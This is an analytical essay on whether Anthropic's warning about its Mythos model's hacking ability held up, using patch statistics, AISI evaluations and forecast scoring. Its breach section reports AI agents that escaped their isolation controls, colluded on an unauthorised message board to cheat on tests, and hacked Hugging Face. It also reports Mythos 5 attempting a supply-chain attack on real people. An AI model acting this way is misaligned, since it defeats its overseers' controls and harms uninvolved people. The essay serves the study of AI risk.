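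Sceptics have some reason to count GPT-2 in Anthropic's record as well as OpenAI's, because three of the seven people who signed the 2019 announcement (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark) later helped found Anthropic.

But one false alarm is little evidence about the next claim, which Laplace's rule of succession would still give a one-in-three chance of being true. The evidence for the two claims also differed greatly. In 2019, OpenAI had samples of text and a list of worries, while in April 2026, Anthropic pointed to flaws in real software that other people could confirm and fix.

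GPT-2 is a better guide to how long withholding a model works. At least five groups replicated it within about six months, so a developer that withholds a model today should expect to gain only months.

### What happened to the flaws Mythos found

Anthropic had promised to report publicly on Project Glasswing within 90 days and did so after 45. In that update, Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities with Mythos. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought Mythos had a better false-alarm rate than human testers. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' figures.

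The figures for open-source software are easier to follow. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the totals for May, and Anthropic gives those for November, which include flaws that its other models found:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
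| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw, and that period had just begun. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Others had more reports than they could handle, and a few had asked Anthropic to slow down.

By November, the 90-day explanation no longer applied to the 1,596 reports from May, which were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from that group, about three in five of the reported flaws would still have been unpatched, as far as Anthropic knew.

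So either maintainers were overwhelmed or they didn't think many of the flaws were worth fixing. These explanations have opposite implications for the danger claim, because unfixed flaws are dangerous only if they're serious. The May figures suggest that both are partly true. Maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 flaws rated high or critical, but only about 2% of the others. They were apparently fixing the worst flaws first, as overworked people would, and ignoring many that mattered less.

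Rejected reports are harder to count. Anthropic's false alarm rate comes from the security firms it engaged, and its dashboard shows how many reports maintainers answered (3,635) but not how many they rejected. Curl's maintainers accepted only one of the five vulnerabilities in their Mythos report, so the firms' low false alarm rate may make the model look more accurate than it is. Anthropic says the number of patches is a more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed flaws, though patches take longer to appear.

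The firms had also confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 of those to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 may duplicate known flaws, but many are probably real flaws that maintainers hadn't heard about. Withholding Mythos gave defenders extra time, but they used much of it to accumulate a backlog of unreported findings.

### The wider release

In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release models like Mythos to the public. Less than six weeks later it released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a broadly available Mythos-class model that blocked security work if it could also help attackers. Anthropic may have improved its safeguards very quickly, been too pessimistic in May, or decided to accept more risk in June. eWeek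 reports that a US directive then forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 worldwide, which interrupted the best real-world test of the safeguards.

Anthropic widened access to the hacking skills more slowly. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code, but they couldn't give the model their own instructions and received only a list of flaws and suggested fixes. In October, Anthropic opened its most capable models to approved security professionals, with three levels of access.

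These releases are consistent with the April warning, because they came with safeguards and Anthropic had written in April that it eventually wanted to offer such models to everyone once it had better safeguards. If Anthropic had released the unrestricted model to everyone a few months later, that would have been strong evidence against its claim.

### Rivals and open-weight models

Rivals quickly reached an ability similar to Mythos's. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by August, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. The best succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos in April. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards.

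Open-weight models are a better test of the danger claim, because people can remove their safeguards and run them where no company can monitor them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months in 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February, but on simulated networks it did only about as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

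If that gap stayed the same, an open model would match the April version of Mythos between August and November 2026. AISI warned against this prediction because it had estimated the gap from models released before the large jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the strongest open model that AISI and CAISI tested that summer, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 22 for Mythos in April and 16 for Opus 4.6 in February. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, which is too close to Mythos's three to tell the models apart. The gap was much clearer on ExploitBench, where Mythos took full control with 21 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 with none. Kimi K3 therefore seems to have been roughly level with the best closed models of five months earlier, as AISI's estimate would suggest, but well below Mythos at writing exploits.

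No open model had clearly reached Mythos's level by August, and it is uncertain whether one did in the autumn. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks in the tests, so open models that catch up may have little to prevent misuse.

### Attacks attributed to AI

It is hard to count how many criminal attacks used AI, because an exploit that a model wrote can look just like one that a person wrote, and attackers rarely say which tools they used. Anthropic could describe the Chinese state-sponsored campaign of September 2025 because the hackers were using its service. If they had downloaded an open-weight model, no company would have had a record of what they asked it to do.

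The number of attributed attacks could fall even as misuse rises, if attackers switch to open models. A better measure would not depend on knowing the attacker's tools. One example is how soon criminals start exploiting a flaw after a fix for it appears. A change in that figure could have other causes, but a developer that predicted the change would deserve some credit.

### The Hugging Face breach

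During internal hacking tests in July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used previously unknown flaws, ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

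The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of ability in real conditions than any test on a simulated network, because Hugging Face is a real company and nobody had planted a route for the agents to find. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI couldn't have invented it to make its models look impressive.

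Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that they examined about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the tests, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

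Those 700 agents shared their discoveries, and most were copies of one internal model, so the breach is a single event rather than 700 successful attacks. The public model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Sol later failed every run on AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy. The internal model may have been more skilled than Sol, Hugging Face may have been an easier target than Zero Energy, or the agents may have achieved more together than one could alone. If cooperation made the difference, tests of a single agent understate what a large group can do.

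Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they kept attacking OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also didn't assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how much damage the agents had done, so outsiders have to rely on the companies for that information.

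The breach refutes the argument that AI models can hack only simulated or undefended systems. It also shows the danger OpenAI later described with Astra, in which a model does damage nobody asked for. It doesn't prove what Anthropic said about Mythos in April, because it involved another company's models three months later.

Mythos's successor, Mythos 5, came close to something similar in July. During a test by AISI, it attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people uninvolved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies'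 models behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. The incident is stronger evidence of what the model is willing to do than of how skilled it is.

### What would have counted against the Mythos claim

If Anthropic's claim was meaningful, some results should have made people believe it less. An outsider could have written these down on 7 April:

- **Reviewers reject most of the reports.** They rejected about 6%, although they rated many of the flaws as less severe than Mythos had.
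- **Other models write exploits just as well.** GPT-5.5 managed two full exploits on ExploitBench, so this didn't happen that spring. If it had scored about 20, Mythos would have added much less danger.
- **Independent testers can't find the ability.** AISI did find it, though only on a network without defenders.
- **Maintainers ignore the serious flaws.** The 14% they had patched by May was too low to settle the matter. If most of those flaws are still unpatched a year later and nobody has exploited them, that should lower our estimate of how much they mattered.
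- **Freely available models match Mythos, and attacks don't increase.** This would be the strongest evidence against severe harm, but it requires an open model that is as good as Mythos and enough time for criminals to use it.

The absence of a disaster in 2026 isn't on the list, because Anthropic's claim never implied that one was likely while the company withheld the model.

### Scoring a developer's record

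Developers rarely make predictions that anyone can score. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that "Mythos-level models will become widely available in the next 6-12 months". This prediction is better than most because it gives dates, but it doesn't define "Mythos-level" or "widely available" and gives no probability. If Fable 5 counts, it came true within weeks, earlier than they said. If only open-weight models count, it may still come true by May 2027.

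A better version would be "There is a 70% chance that by 22 May 2027, a model that anyone can download will fully exploit at least 20 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench," because everyone could then agree on whether it came true.

The Brier score measures how accurate such forecasts are. For each forecast, you subtract the probability from 1 if the event happened or from 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

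Suppose an invented developer and an invented sceptic make four forecasts about a new model for the following year:

| Forecast | Developer | Sceptic | Happened? | Developer's penalty | Sceptic's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers confirm 1,000 serious flaws | 90% | 40% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| A rival's public model matches it within six months | 70% | 90% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.01 |
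| Maintainers patch half of the reported flaws | 60% | 20% | No | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Criminals use such a model to cause $1 billion of damage | 30% | 2% | No | 0.09 | 0.0004 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.14** | **0.10** |

The sceptic scores slightly better overall, despite being badly wrong about the flaws, but four forecasts are far too few to show who is the better judge. If the developer's probabilities were exactly right and the four events were independent, the sceptic would still score better about a quarter of the time.

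The overall score also hides the fact that the developer judged its model's abilities well but was too confident about what other people would do with the results. An outsider could trust what it next claims a model can do, but discount its next claim about harm.

When disasters are rare, the more accurate forecaster can still lead people to worse decisions. Suppose the developer keeps giving a 30% chance of disaster for each new model, the sceptic keeps saying 2%, and the true rate is 10%. In the long run the sceptic will score better for accuracy. But if a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance is above 5%, people who listened to the sceptic would wrongly skip it every time.

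Forecasts can also help with the problem of successful prevention. A developer could give two probabilities, such as a 5% chance of a major attack if it withholds the model and a 30% chance if it releases it. Only one of these can be scored for that model. But if the developer withholds the model and a rival releases a similar one without safeguards, the outcome provides some evidence about the 30% forecast.

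Developers should make the same kind of forecast when they say that a model is safe. Before July, OpenAI could have published the probability that its internal tests would lead to a break-in at another company. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, so there was no launch announcement to score. A record of only the dangers that developers announce would omit that breach.
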